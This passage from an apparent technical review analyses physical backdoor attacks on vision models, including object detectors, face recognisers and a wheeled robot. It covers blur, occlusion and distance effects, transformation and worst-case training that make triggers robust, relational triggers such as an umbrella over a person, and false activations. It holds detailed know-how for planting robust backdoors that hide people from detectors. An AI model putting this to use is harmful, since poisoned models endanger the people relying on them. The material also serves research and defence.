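| Gaussian blur | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| Motion blur, whole frame | 85.7 | 77.9 |
| Motion blur, local | 73.8 | 63.0 |
| Half the trigger covered | 90.7 | 88.4 |
| Three-quarters covered | 68.1 | 66.0 |

Low resolution barely changed the attack success rate (ASR), while halving the trigger's size lowered it by over 15 percentage points. This trigger evidently depends more on the area it covers than on fine detail. JPEG compression increased the ASR. At quality 10, it rose from 43% to 76% when the user supplied the object's full outline, which makes the attack much harder. The increase may not be due to the trigger, because the attack counts as successful when the model fails to outline the object, and heavy compression may cause that even without a trigger.

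### Motion blur

Gaussian blur imitates an out-of-focus lens. Wenger and colleagues also mention movement as a cause of blur, but movement smears the image along a line, which their test does not reproduce.

The length of the smear follows from the pinhole formula. While the sensor collects light for a time t, an object moving sideways at speed v travels a distance vt. At distance Z, with a focal length of f pixels, this covers

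s = fvt/Z

pixels in the image. Take the example camera, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and a person 2 m away who walks sideways at 1 m/s. With an exposure of 1/50 of a second, the smear is 1,000 × 1 × 0.02 ÷ 2 = 10 pixels. A 6 cm trigger at that distance is 30 pixels wide, so the smear is a third of its width.

Dividing the smear by the trigger's width in the image, fW/Z, gives vt/W. The focal length and distance cancel out, so the smeared fraction depends only on the speed, the exposure time and the trigger's real width. Stepping back shortens the smear in pixels, but the trigger shrinks by the same factor, so the smear still covers a third of it. If the camera doubles the exposure time to 1/25 of a second in dim light, the smear covers two-thirds of the same trigger's width.

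When a camera pans at ω radians per second, objects near the centre of the frame smear by about fωt pixels at any distance, where f is the focal length in pixels and t is the exposure time. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pan of 10 degrees per second and an exposure of 1/50 of a second, the smear is about 3.5 pixels. This is a small part of a trigger 30 pixels wide, but more than half the width of the same trigger at 10 m, where it covers 6 pixels.

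The effect of motion blur also depends on the direction of the pattern. Suppose the trigger has vertical black and white stripes, each 5 pixels wide. A sideways smear of 10 pixels averages one black and one white stripe at every point inside the pattern, which turns it grey. The same smear leaves horizontal stripes unchanged except at their ends. Gaussian blur would weaken both patterns equally.

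In the video segmentation test, motion blur weakened the attack more than Gaussian blur did, but this ranking depends on how strong each blur is. Local motion blur, presumably applied only around the trigger, weakened the attack more than blur across the whole frame. One plausible reason is that blurring the whole frame also makes the object harder to outline, which helps an attacker who wants the outline to disappear.

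The attack rarely failed in Ma and colleagues' T-shirt videos, even though the people in them were moving. Short exposures may explain this. The team filmed at 60 frames per second, so each exposure lasted at most 1/60 of a second. A person crossing the view at 1 m/s moves less than 2 cm in that time, about 3% of the width of a 50 cm shirt. In many of the videos people walked towards the camera, which causes even less sideways blur. A small sticker on a fast-moving car would be a much harder test.

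*ARMOR* (2026) photographed fast-moving adversarial patches rather than backdoor triggers. Driving real cars fast in a small space is dangerous, so the researchers used three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors. The patches still worked under motion blur. An undefended detector had a confidence of only 0.11 in the cars and a fine-tuned one 0.23, against 0.59 for a detector trained to resist such patches. Toys are a reasonable substitute because the blur relative to the patch's width is vt/W, where v is speed, t is exposure time and W is the width. With the same exposure time, a 2 cm patch moving at 0.5 m/s has the same relative blur as a 1 m patch at 25 m/s (90 km/h). A similar experiment could be done with a backdoor trigger.

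### Partly covered triggers

None of the photographed tests isolates the effect of covering part of a trigger. The sticker test in *BadCLIP++* combined it with changes in angle, distance and light. Ma and colleagues show an example where the attack still works in dim backlight with part of the bear blocked. They give no separate rate for such frames, and they don't record how often another person hid the shirt in their crowd scenes.

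In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) relabelled existing photographs instead of staging new ones, using objects that happened to appear in them, such as jeans, chairs and wheels, as triggers. The average ASR was 68% for pictures from the Open Images collection and 58% for those from ImageNet. These rates are well below those for most of the worn objects, and partial covering may be one reason. But the triggers also varied in size, position and design (one pair of jeans differs from another), so the gap can't be attributed to any single cause.

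Digital tests give a rough idea of how occlusion affects a trigger. In the video segmentation test, when the user marked the object with a point, the stamped trigger lost only one percentage point with half of it covered, but 24 percentage points with three-quarters covered. Pasquini and Böhme found that it can also matter which part is missing.

Real objects that cover a trigger can disrupt it more than a digital mask that removes one solid piece. If a hand hides half of a trigger 30 pixels wide, a piece 15 pixels wide remains. Six strands of hair can hide the same total width but leave six strips, each 2.5 pixels wide. After a detector shrinks the frame from 1,920 to 416 pixels, each strip is about half a pixel wide and its colour merges with that of the hair. A hand near the face can instead help the attacker, because it may also cover features that identify the person.

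A test of occlusion could use three photographs of the same person in the same pose and light: one with the trigger uncovered, one with a card over a measured part of it, and one with the card over an equal area beside it. Comparing the first and third photographs would show how much the card itself changes the model's output, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of hiding part of the trigger.

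## Training on simulated changes of view and light

A backdoor learned from a static trigger often fails when the trigger moves, shrinks or darkens. Several research teams have therefore used transformation training, in which software randomly rotates, scales, brightens or blurs the poisoned images to imitate real viewing conditions. Other teams photographed the trigger in more settings, or used the position of one object relative to another as the trigger.

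### Averaging over random changes

The method comes from research on adversarial examples. Like a backdoor trigger, an adversarial pattern that fools a model in an image file may stop working when someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. In 2018, Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok published a remedy called expectation over transformation, which searches for patterns that fool a model on average across many random views. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to backdoors.

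With an adversarial example, the model stays the same and the pattern changes. In transformation training, the trigger stays the same and the model's weights change. Li and colleagues write the goal as an average loss. In simplified form, training looks for the weights w that minimise

L_clean(w) + average over θ of L_attack(w, θ)

Here θ is one random setting of the transformation, such as mirroring the image and shrinking it by three pixels. L_clean is the loss on clean images, and L_attack is the loss on the poisoned images after that transformation.

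Averaging the loss over transformed copies of an image can change which network training favours. Suppose the loss on a poisoned image is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the attacker's label. Network A responds only to the original trigger, so p is 0.99 for the original but 0.05 for a shifted copy and 0.05 for a darkened one. Network B gives 0.9 for all three. Training on a static trigger favours A, which has the lower loss on the original (0.01 against 0.11). When the loss is averaged over all three versions, A's rises to 2.0 and B's is still 0.11, so transformation training favours B.

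The average covers only the changes the researchers simulate. If they rotate the trigger by at most 30 degrees, training does not optimize for a response at 60 degrees.

Li and colleagues shrank poisoned images by up to four pixels, placed them at random in the original frame and sometimes mirrored them. This gives 110 versions of each image, counting only whole-pixel shifts. Averaging over all of them would take a lot of computing, so the researchers drew one version at random each time a poisoned image came up in training.

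### Control over training and control over images

Altering a poisoned image afresh each time the network sees it requires control over the training process. An attacker who trains a model for a customer has this control, but someone who only contributes images to a dataset does not. Xue and colleagues used 50 poisoned images, trained for 30 rounds and altered each poisoned image with a probability of 50% in each round, so the network saw about 750 altered versions. Someone contributing 50 image files could supply only 50 versions. Xue and colleagues describe their attack as data poisoning, which usually means that the attacker has access only to the data, but their transformations run during training.

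*NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who can only contribute images. The attacker has examples of the target class but does not know the rest of the dataset, and the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Altering 0.05% of the training images gave stamped triggers an attack success rate (ASR) of 85.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. For physical objects, Zeng and colleagues adapted the trigger itself to real-world variation and demonstrated this version in a video. This approach is closer to the original method for adversarial examples.

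Ordinary objects are harder to use as triggers in this way. Dao, Doan and Wong point out in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* that existing attacks with such objects require the attacker to change labels. A contributor cannot do that if someone else labels the images.

Many developers randomly flip, crop and recolour all their training images so that the model tolerates variation. If some of those images already contain a trigger, the trigger goes through the same changes, and the developer unintentionally trains the model on altered versions of it.

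Li and colleagues shifted the photographs before adding the static patch, so the patch stayed in place. If the patch had already been in the image files, the same shift would have moved it.

Ordinary augmentation can also weaken a backdoor. A random crop may cut the trigger out of a poisoned image, leaving an image with the attacker's label but no trigger. Wenger and colleagues augmented their photographs of people wearing trigger objects but did not train the same models without augmentation, so their results don't show whether augmentation helped the backdoor.

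Further training by a buyer can weaken a backdoor too. Ma and colleagues took a CenterNet detector with the T-shirt backdoor and retrained it on clean images to recognise two more kinds of object. The backdoor's average ASR in their videos fell from 99.0% to 78.5%. The fall varied between scenes, and in one outdoor video the rate dropped from 97.1% to 52.6%.

### Moved and shrunken patches

Li and colleagues compared ordinary and transformation training on the small CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent for unaltered test images and for images that their ShrinkPad defence shrank by four pixels and then padded.

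| Attack | Network | Unaltered, static training | Unaltered, transformation training | Shrunk, static training | Shrunk, transformation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque patch | VGG-19 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.6 | 100.0 |
| Opaque patch | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.5 | 100.0 |
| Faint patch | VGG-19 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 1.8 | 98.7 |
| Faint patch | ResNet-34 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 99.5 |
| Label-consistent | VGG-19 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 3.7 | 90.9 |
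| Label-consistent | ResNet-34 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 4.8 | 98.7 |

The network, trigger and data were the same in this comparison, and only the random changes differed. For the opaque patch on VGG-19, transformation training raised the ASR on shrunken images from 1.6% to 100%. The patch was therefore fragile because of the training, not because of a fixed property of the network.

The test favoured the attack, though, because the defence used the same kinds of change as the training, with the same limit of four pixels. The results don't show whether the network would have tolerated changes absent from training, such as a tilted patch.

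On VGG-19, transformation training lowered the attack success rate of the label-consistent attack on unaltered images by almost ten percentage points. Li and colleagues suggest that this attack used too few poisoned images for the network to learn a varying trigger.

They then printed some poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures with the opaque patch and photographed them from near and far. The network trained with transformations gave the attacker's label for every photograph, while the one from static training failed. They report neither the number of photographs nor a success rate for the static version. Even ten successes out of ten would be consistent with a true rate as low as 74%.

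The camera test also resembled the digital one because the patch was part of the printed picture. Moving the camera away shrank both together, much as the shrinking defence does. A sticker on a real object can also catch the light differently from its surroundings or sit in an unexpected place.

### Five transformations for face recognition

Xue and colleagues tested their transformation training method, PTB (physical transformations for backdoors), with real objects on people's faces. The triggers were a 6 by 6 cm black square, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses. The poisoned images were photographs of people wearing the object, so the trigger had been through a camera before training.

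In each round of training, a poisoned image had a 50% chance of staying unchanged. Otherwise, the software applied five transformations:

- Distance: scaling the image by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2.
- Angle: turning the flat image horizontally and vertically by up to 90 degrees, as if the camera were to the side, above or below.
- Rotation: turning the image within its own plane, to imitate a tilted head.
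- Brightness: making the image lighter or darker.
- Noise: adding random values to the pixels.

The model was VGGFace, a 16-layer face recogniser. Xue and colleagues retrained its last three layers to identify 100 people from a collection of YouTube videos, with 100 training images per person. Without a backdoor, it recognised 96.3% of the test images correctly.

The researchers photographed the triggers in a simple scene, where nothing interfered with the view, and in a complex scene, which combined several difficult conditions. For each combination of trigger, scene and training method, they repeated the attack with five different target people, using 20 photographs each time.

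The table gives the average ASR in per cent from *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, with the lowest and highest results among the five targets in brackets.

| Trigger | Simple scene, without PTB | Simple scene, with PTB | Complex scene, without PTB | Complex scene, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91 (75–100) | 99 (95–100) | 5 (0–25) | 78 (65–90) |
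| Triangle | 96 (85–100) | 97 (85–100) | 11 (0–35) | 82 (60–95) |
| Glasses | 96 (90–100) | 100 (100–100) | 9 (0–20) | 79 (70–90) |
| Square on chin | 87 (85–90) | 97 (90–100) | 10 (0–30) | 75 (65–85) |

The transformations made little difference in the simple scene and a very large one in the complex scene. In the complex scene, the attack's success rate was at most 35% for every target without them and at least 60% with them. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large, even though each average is based on at most 100 results. If Xue and colleagues used the same 20 photographs for all five targets, the averages are weaker evidence of how the attack would work in other places.

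Adding more poisoned images did not have the same effect as the transformations. Xue and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images from 5 to 100 for one target. With 50 images, the ASR in the simple scene was 100% with or without the transformations. In the complex scene, it was 90% with them and 15% without them, and the rate without them stayed low even with more images.

Xue, He and colleagues added a second collection of faces in *PTB*, the 2022 journal version. In complex conditions, the average attack success rate rose from 21% to 78% for the square, from 20% to 86% for the triangle and from 13% to 85% for the glasses.

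The experiments measure the combined effect of the five transformations, but not the effect of each one. Adding noise may have contributed nothing, or rotating the image may have accounted for most of the gain. Xue and colleagues also don't give the distances, angles or light levels of the complex scene, so readers can't tell how difficult it was.

The comparison also lacks a control. Xue and colleagues transformed the poisoned images but not the clean ones, so tilted, dark or noisy faces may have been more common among images labelled as the target. The model could have learned to associate those features with the target. Testing photographs of the same faces in the complex scene without a trigger would show whether this happened, but the reported tests in that scene all include one.

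### How much distance the scaling covers

A trigger's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance Z, so scaling an image by a factor s gives the trigger the width it would have at distance Z/s. A factor of 0.8 is equivalent to moving the trigger 25% farther away, and a factor of 1.2 to moving it about 17% closer.

Xue and colleagues' scaling factors of 0.8 to 1.2, applied to a photograph taken at 1 m, imitate distances from 0.83 to 1.25 m. Imitating 5 m would take a factor of 0.2, and 10 m a factor of 0.1. For a detector that receives the whole camera frame, their range is far too narrow to represent a person walking across a room.

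Face recognition software enlarges the cropped face to a standard size, so the range reasonably imitates looser and tighter crops.

Scaling a photograph does not imitate the loss of detail with distance. In the example camera from the section on distance, a 6 cm square shrinks from 60 pixels wide at 1 m to 12 at 5 m, but scaling the nearer photograph by 0.8 still leaves 48. This probably mattered little for Xue and colleagues' triggers, because a plain black square has no fine detail to lose, but it could matter much more for a detailed pattern.

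### Trigger size and worst-case changes in detectors

Detectors have the same difficulty with real objects. Doan et al. found in 2024 that attacks with synthetic triggers generalise poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs (cited in Dunnett et al.).

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues trained YOLOv5 not to detect people marked with a trigger, a picture of a face. They scaled the trigger to each person's bounding box instead of at random, so it was smaller on people who were farther away.

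In digital tests, the attack success rate was 85.9% when the trigger's size varied during training. When the size was fixed, the rate was between 31% and 50%, and was highest for the smallest trigger, which was 20 pixels wide. The comparison may not completely isolate the effect of size, because the paper lists identical results for a detector that also had an additional training step. When Qian and colleagues left out part of that step, the rate was 80.1%, so varying the size still seems to explain most of the gain.

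Qian and colleagues also tested single transformations from earlier work on classifiers. *BadDet*, an existing attack on detectors, had an ASR of 20.4%. This changed to 21.4% with changes in distance, 24.0% with rotation, 18.1% with changes in brightness and 17.3% with noise. They argue that one kind of change covers too little of the variation in real scenes. The results also suggest that the large gains in face recognition do not necessarily carry over to detectors.

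In their additional step, the software searches for the changes to the trigger's pixels that disrupt the backdoor most, then trains the detector to respond to the trigger despite them. This replaces training on an average over random changes, which can leave weak points because random changes may rarely include the most harmful ones. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, on digitally altered test images for detectors with and without this step, both trained with variable trigger sizes.

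| Change to the test images | Without worst-case step | With worst-case step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| Noise, variance 0.1 | 83.8 | 85.5 |
| Noise, variance 0.3 | 58.7 | 82.1 |
| Noise, variance 0.4 | 48.1 | 66.8 |
| Motion blur, strength 20 | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| Motion blur, strength 50 | 21.2 | 34.1 |
| Rain, 250 drops | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Colour saturation × 0.2 | 25.4 | 45.1 |
| Colour saturation × 0.8 | 55.4 | 67.8 |
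| Colour saturation × 1.2 | 16.0 | 38.0 |

The step improved results under every change in the table but lowered them by about two percentage points on unaltered images. It helped most against moderately strong noise. Both detectors still failed most of the time under strong motion blur, probably because too little of the pattern remained.

Qian and colleagues use saturation, the strength of the colours, to represent changes in light. But a lamp or a cloud mainly changes brightness, so these rows are better evidence about faded colours than about dim or bright scenes.

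A further experiment used rendered people in trigger T-shirts in a virtual world, where one factor could be changed at a time. The clean detector almost always found the people. At 2 m, the comparison attack succeeded in 91.7% of cases and the robust version in 100%. At 12 m, the rates were 12.5% and 79.2%. With the person turned by 60 degrees, they were only 4.2% and 29.2%, so training helped much less with angle than with distance. All the percentages are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each condition had only 24 images.

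The final test used nine videos of a real printed T-shirt, filmed in a corridor and on a rooftop in sun and rain. The robust version succeeded in 36% to 78% of cases, against 3% to 22% for the comparison attack. A clean detector missed the person in at most 5% of cases, so ordinary detection errors explain little of the effect.

The improvement in these videos could come from variable size, worst-case training or both. Qian and colleagues name *BadDet* as a baseline in one place and use their own variable-size detector in another, and they don't say which one they filmed.

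### Extra photographs in difficult conditions

Ma and colleagues photographed difficult conditions instead of simulating them. Adding 50 images of the blue T-shirt in poor light and at long range raised the average ASR of YOLOv3 in 16 attack videos from 85.9% to 97.9%.

Most of the gain came from a few videos. The table lists the ASR (%) for the seven that Ma and colleagues identify as greatly improved.

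| Video | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor, wearer turning by 150° | 67.2 | 88.6 |
| Corridor with backlight | 79.3 | 98.1 |
| Outdoors, up to 7 m | 77.1 | 100 |
| Car park, first video | 83.4 | 100 |
| Car park, third video | 70.4 | 100 |
| Basketball court, second video | 72.1 | 100 |
| Basketball court, third video | 58.2 | 100 |

The extra images may have helped because they showed new conditions or because they increased the number of poisoned images by 10%. Training another copy of the detector with 50 more photographs taken in ordinary light and at ordinary distances would have distinguished between these explanations. Ma and colleagues did not report such a control.

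The researchers added the images to improve results in difficult scenes and measured the effect on the same set of videos, so the average of 97.9% may be somewhat high for new locations. Several of the largest gains were in dark or distant scenes, which still supports the idea that conditions mattered.

Unlike simulated changes, photographs contain real shadows, folds and camera noise, but they include only the combinations of conditions that occurred during filming. The basketball images generated by Zhang and colleagues are a third source of variety, though their test did not isolate the effect of these images.

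### A printed patch for a robot

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, tested a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that steers using a camera and a laser distance sensor. They trained its control system in a simulator using reinforcement learning, which rewarded good driving. A printed patch on the floor then made the real robot turn, stop or drive straight towards an obstacle.

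An image generator produced many variants of the patch during training, and software altered each one further. Huang and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and tested each version on the real robot. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Version | ASR with patch | Goal reached without patch |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 83.5 | 89.1 |
| Without random alterations | 56.7 | 88.5 |
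| One fixed patch instead of generated variants | 43.4 | 86.0 |
| Poisoned moments chosen at random | 51.6 | 90.2 |

Removing the random alterations lowered the attack success rate by 27 percentage points and left normal driving almost unchanged. Everything else was the same, so the difference is due to the alterations. Huang and colleagues don't state the number of trials, so the uncertainty in these figures is unclear.

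The alterations alone were not enough. Huang and colleagues applied them to three earlier attacks, which succeeded only 21% to 57% of the time with the same training algorithm. With another algorithm, those attacks succeeded 12% to 47% of the time, and the new attack 76%.

It is also unclear which alterations the robot's training included. The main text lists scaling, perspective, rotation, brightness, contrast, colour and partial covering, but the detailed description in the appendix has only brightness, contrast, covering and scaling. The appendix's scaling resizes the patch by a factor of 0.6 to 2.2 and then returns it to its original size. This removes some detail, as distance would, but does not change the patch's size in the image.

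### Relations between objects as triggers

A trigger can be an arrangement of objects instead of a particular pattern. In their attack with a person under an umbrella of any colour, Zhao and colleagues define the trigger by the relative positions of the two objects' boxes. The top of the person's box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges must lie within the umbrella's width.

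The attacker can change only the labels, not the images or the training. In a standard collection of 118,287 photographs, 1,779 already contained the required arrangement. These show different people and umbrellas in many places, so the detector learned from natural variety instead of simulated changes.

Besides the six videos that varied light, angle and distance, Zhao and colleagues filmed three that varied the umbrella's position and used different people and umbrellas. The average ASR in these three was 95.4% to 98.0%, depending on the detector and attack type, slightly below the 98.8% to 99.7% in the other six. Failures tended to occur when the umbrella was near the edge of the permitted range, where false activations also occurred.

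Zhao and colleagues looked inside YOLOv3 for signs that it had learned the relation between the person and the umbrella. The detector divides the image into grids with different cell sizes. The cells at the person's position gave a high probability for the attacker's class on a coarser grid but not on a finer one, probably because each cell in the finer grid responds to an area too small to include both objects. This supports the idea that the detector used both.

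The comparison with visual patterns is incomplete. The umbrella's size and the variety of the training photographs could each explain part of the reliability, and Zhao and colleagues did not separate either from the effect of using a relation.

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor attack that uses the overlap between two objects in the image. When a person overlaps with a car, for example, the detector may label the person a pizza or draw no box around them. The attack exploits non-maximum suppression, the step in which a detector removes duplicate boxes. When two boxes overlap strongly, this step normally keeps the one with the higher confidence score. The backdoor changes the boxes and their scores so that the step discards the correct box.

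Across four versions of YOLO, the attack success rate was 78.5% to 89.2% on images from one standard dataset and 90.7% to 98.0% on images from another. Huo and colleagues also show the attack outdoors with real cars and pedestrians. They describe the person's disappearance as stable across viewpoints and distances, but *Phantom* gives no success rates for the outdoor examples.

They also call the attack "highly sensitive" to the trigger's size and location. Geometry helps to explain this, because a small change in the camera's position can create or remove the overlap between two objects. Suppose a person stands 5 m from the example camera and a car is 10 m away. If the camera moves 1 m sideways, the person shifts by 1,000 × 1 ÷ 5 = 200 pixels in the image and the car by 100. So the person moves 100 pixels relative to the car, which is the full width of a person 50 cm across at that distance.

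An umbrella and the person holding it are at nearly the same distance, so in the image they shift together and shrink together as they move away. This makes their arrangement much more stable than an overlap between separate objects. The umbrella attack and *Phantom* both avoid depending on one printed pattern, but only the umbrella attack has measured success rates for real scenes. *Phantom* also has no effect on detectors without non-maximum suppression, such as DETR.

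### Changes that simulations leave out

The experiments simulated different changes that occur in front of a camera. The table shows what each one varied during training.

| Change | CIFAR-10 patch | Face triggers (PTB) | Detector trigger (2023) | Robot patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 4 of 32 pixels smaller | × 0.8 to 1.2 | Matched to the person | Loss of detail only |
| View from the side | No | Flat image turned | No | In the main text only |
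| Brightness | No | Yes | Through worst-case pixel changes | × 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Noise | No | Yes | Through worst-case pixel changes | No |
| Partial covering | No | No | No | 25% of patches |

None of them specifically simulated shadows, glare, folds or printing errors. A brightness setting changes the whole trigger by one factor, so it can't imitate a shadow that falls on only part of the pattern. Reducing the contrast imitates glare better, but real glare may cover only one corner.

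Editing a photograph also differs from changing the light before the photograph is taken. If part of a trigger is overexposed, its pixels all have the value 255. Darkening the file by 30% changes them to a uniform 178 or 179. A shorter exposure would have recorded the detail missing from the file.

Rotating a flat photograph simulates a turned head poorly, because it can't reveal hidden parts of the face or shift glasses relative to the eyes. If Xue and colleagues chose angles evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, a third of them were above 60 degrees, where a flat image appears less than half as wide. The model may have learned little about real side views from those images.

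In the face experiments, the random changes moved the whole photograph, so the trigger stayed in the same place on the face. Xue and colleagues tested a square on the forehead and one on the chin, but did not report whether a model trained with one position responded to the other.

Printing errors matter less when the training images are photographs of the physical trigger. Xue and colleagues' model learned the colour of the real square or glasses as a camera records it, so the software only had to add variation. The robot's control system learned its patches entirely in a simulator, so its 83.5% success rate reflects any losses caused by the printer, floor and real camera.

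## Activation by things that are not the trigger

Transformation training makes a model respond to many views of a trigger, but a model that responds to a tilted, faded or half-lit bear on a blue shirt may also respond to a different cartoon on a blue shirt. Two error rates describe this problem. The missed-trigger rate is the share of images with the trigger on which the model fails to give the attacker's output, so it equals 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR). The false activation rate is the share of images without the trigger on which the model gives that output.

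### How tolerance affects both errors

Suppose a detector scores every shirt from 0 to 100 by how closely it resembles the trigger, and ignores the wearer if the score is above a threshold. Ten photographs of the trigger shirt, taken in different light and from different angles, score 95, 92, 90, 85, 80, 72, 66, 58, 50 and 35. Ten photographs of other blue shirts score 62, 55, 48, 40, 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5.

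| Threshold | Missed triggers | False activations |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 60 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 45 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false activations. Training can reduce both if it changes the scores. Training on varied photographs of the trigger raises its low scores, and training on correctly labeled photographs of similar shirts lowers those shirts' scores. If the three lowest trigger scores rise by 15 points and the three highest scores of the other shirts fall by 15, a threshold of 60 gives one miss and no false activations.

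Missed and false activations can both increase when many real cases lie close to the boundary. Zhao and colleagues tested their attack with a person under an umbrella on frames in which the umbrella was outside the required position. The average false activation rate was between 0.47% and 3.92%, depending on the detector and the type of attack. In the video with a second umbrella, YOLOv8 failed to label the person a stop sign in 7.5% of the frames with the right arrangement and wrongly applied that label in 11.0% of the frames without it. In the other two videos, it missed at most 1.9% and falsely activated in at most 0.8%. Many frames in the second-umbrella video were borderline, for example with a person's shoulder almost level with the umbrella's edge.

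Zhao and colleagues consider such false activations a notable difference from backdoors based on visual patterns. However, tests with T-shirts produced an even higher false activation rate for one pattern.

### Blue shirts without the bear

Ma and colleagues wanted their backdoor to hide a person from the detector only when the person wore a blue shirt with the cartoon bear on it. The training images also showed volunteers in black or yellow shirts with the same bear, and the researchers drew normal boxes around them. The backdoored detectors found people in these shirts and in bear shirts of two colours that were not in the training images.

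To test the blue colour without the bear, they used the clip of people walking away from the camera. The person in the trigger shirt went undetected in 0.75% of the frames. This rate is low, but a back view differs from a front view in more than the missing bear, so a plain blue shirt seen from the front would have been a more direct test.

Ma and colleagues then bought three blue shirts with other patterns and filmed a short video of each. The false activation rates were 0.42%, 14.5% and 0%. They do not name the detector or give the length of the videos. In a ten-second clip at 60 frames per second, 14.5% would be 87 frames, which could be a single failure lasting about a second and a half. They also report no result for a clean detector on these videos, so ordinary misses could explain the 0.42%. Ordinary misses are less likely to explain the 14.5%, since the other two videos had almost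 none.

Ma and colleagues attribute the 14.5% to a gap in the training images. These images included people in bear shirts of other colours with boxes around them, so the detector learned that the colour mattered. They didn't include anyone in a blue shirt with another pattern and a box around them, so nothing in the poisoned images taught the detector that the bear mattered too. The researchers expect that adding such images would reduce the error, but they did not test this. This gap can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three unfamiliar patterns caused almost no false activations. The second pattern may have looked more like the bear to the detector.

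### Accidental activation when the labels are correct

Dao and colleagues took 8,104 extra photographs to measure false activations in their clean-label attack, which uses correctly labelled images and is meant to work only when one particular person wears one particular accessory. They tested whether that person could activate the backdoor with a similar object, and whether other people could activate it with the real accessory. The table gives the results as percentages, with and without a countermeasure against accidental activation.

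| Trigger | Countermeasure | ASR | Intended wearer, similar object | Other people, real trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake beard | No | 98.7 | 50.8 | 12.5 |
| Fake beard | Yes | 98.7 | 49.7 | 3.9 |
| Sunglasses | No | 97.5 | 0.7 | 13.9 |
| Sunglasses | Yes | 97.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The countermeasure changes how the attacker calculates the faint noise added to the training images, penalising noise that would make the model give the target's name to other people wearing the accessory. This reduced the false activation rate for those people by more than two-thirds without lowering the ASR. It barely changed the rate for similar objects, which is unsurprising because the calculation includes other people but no other objects.

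The countermeasure also requires photographs of other people wearing the trigger. Elsewhere, Dao and colleagues say that one advantage of their attack is that the attacker does not need such photographs.

The gap between 50.8% and 0.7% does not show that beards are generally more prone to false activation than sunglasses. Dao and colleagues chose three similar objects for each trigger and describe the choice as entirely subjective. The objects for the sunglasses included a headband, which a model could easily distinguish from sunglasses.

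### Target answers without any trigger

A backdoor can activate without an object similar to the trigger. Pasquini and Böhme tested their backdoored face recogniser on clean photographs and grouped the results by the face's position relative to the area the trigger square would have covered. The table gives the results as percentages. The original model, which had no backdoor, never output the target's name.

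| Position of the face | Original model correct | Backdoored model correct | Backdoored model names target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the trigger area | 54 | 48 | 32 |
| Outline touches the area | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| Outline and mouth in the area | 97 | 91 | 6 |

In the first group, the backdoored model was wrong 52% of the time, and more than 60% of its wrong answers were the target. If its wrong answers had been random among the 2,622 people it could identify, about 0.04% of them would have been the target.

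Pasquini and Böhme conclude that the poisoning biased the model towards the target on photographs that were already difficult for the original model. Retraining may have slightly raised the target's score on every image. If it added 3 points, the model would still choose the right name when a clear face adds 10 points to that name's score, but would choose the target, without a trigger, when a small face adds only 2. This bias also explains part of the attack's higher success rate on photographs where the square missed the face, since the model would have labelled about a third of them as the target even without the square.

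The age-estimation model shows the same problem more strongly. The original model was right only about 55% of the time. After poisoning, almost all errors were predictions of the target class, ages 0 to 2. The ASR never fell below 40%, even with no trigger present.

A weak model can therefore make a trigger look robust. Let b be the share of images that receive the target answer without a trigger, and r the share on which the trigger itself produces that answer. If the trigger is equally likely to work on all images, the measured rate is

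ASR = r + (1 − r)b

With b = 40% and r = 75%, the ASR is 85%, roughly the age model's starting point. Suppose rotating the trigger makes it work half as often, so that r falls to 37.5%. The ASR then falls only to 62.5%, a loss of about a quarter. In a model with b = 0, the same rotation would halve the ASR from 75% to 37.5%. This difference could explain the age model's flatter curves.

If a backdoored model also defaults to the target class when images are dim, blurred or taken from a distance, its attack success rate (ASR) can stay high even when the model can no longer detect the trigger.

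### One backdoor and many patterns

Some studies have deliberately searched for other patterns that activate a backdoor. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, did this without the original trigger or the training data. They made a version of the poisoned classifier that was less sensitive to noise and altered clean images until this version misclassified them. Patches of distinctive colour appeared in the altered images, and the researchers used these colours, or cut-outs of the patches, as new triggers. These worked as well as the original or better, including on other images. The same procedure did not break clean classifiers.

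The colours usually resembled those of the original trigger, except when that trigger was random noise. This suggests the classifiers had learned the trigger's colours more than its exact design. An ordinary object of the right colour might therefore activate such a backdoor, although Sun and colleagues tested only digital patches.

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, trained 50 networks, each with an image of a real accessory as its trigger: a pair of sunglasses, a bow tie, a fake moustache, a hat or a mask. For each network, they then searched a second collection of 50 images of similar but not identical items for one that activated the backdoor. The items they found produced the target answer for 94.4% of images on average.

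In 92% of the networks, the search found an item that worked on more than 80% of images. The five best candidates included one of the same type and colour as the real trigger in only 74% of the networks, so in some networks an item of a different type or colour worked well.

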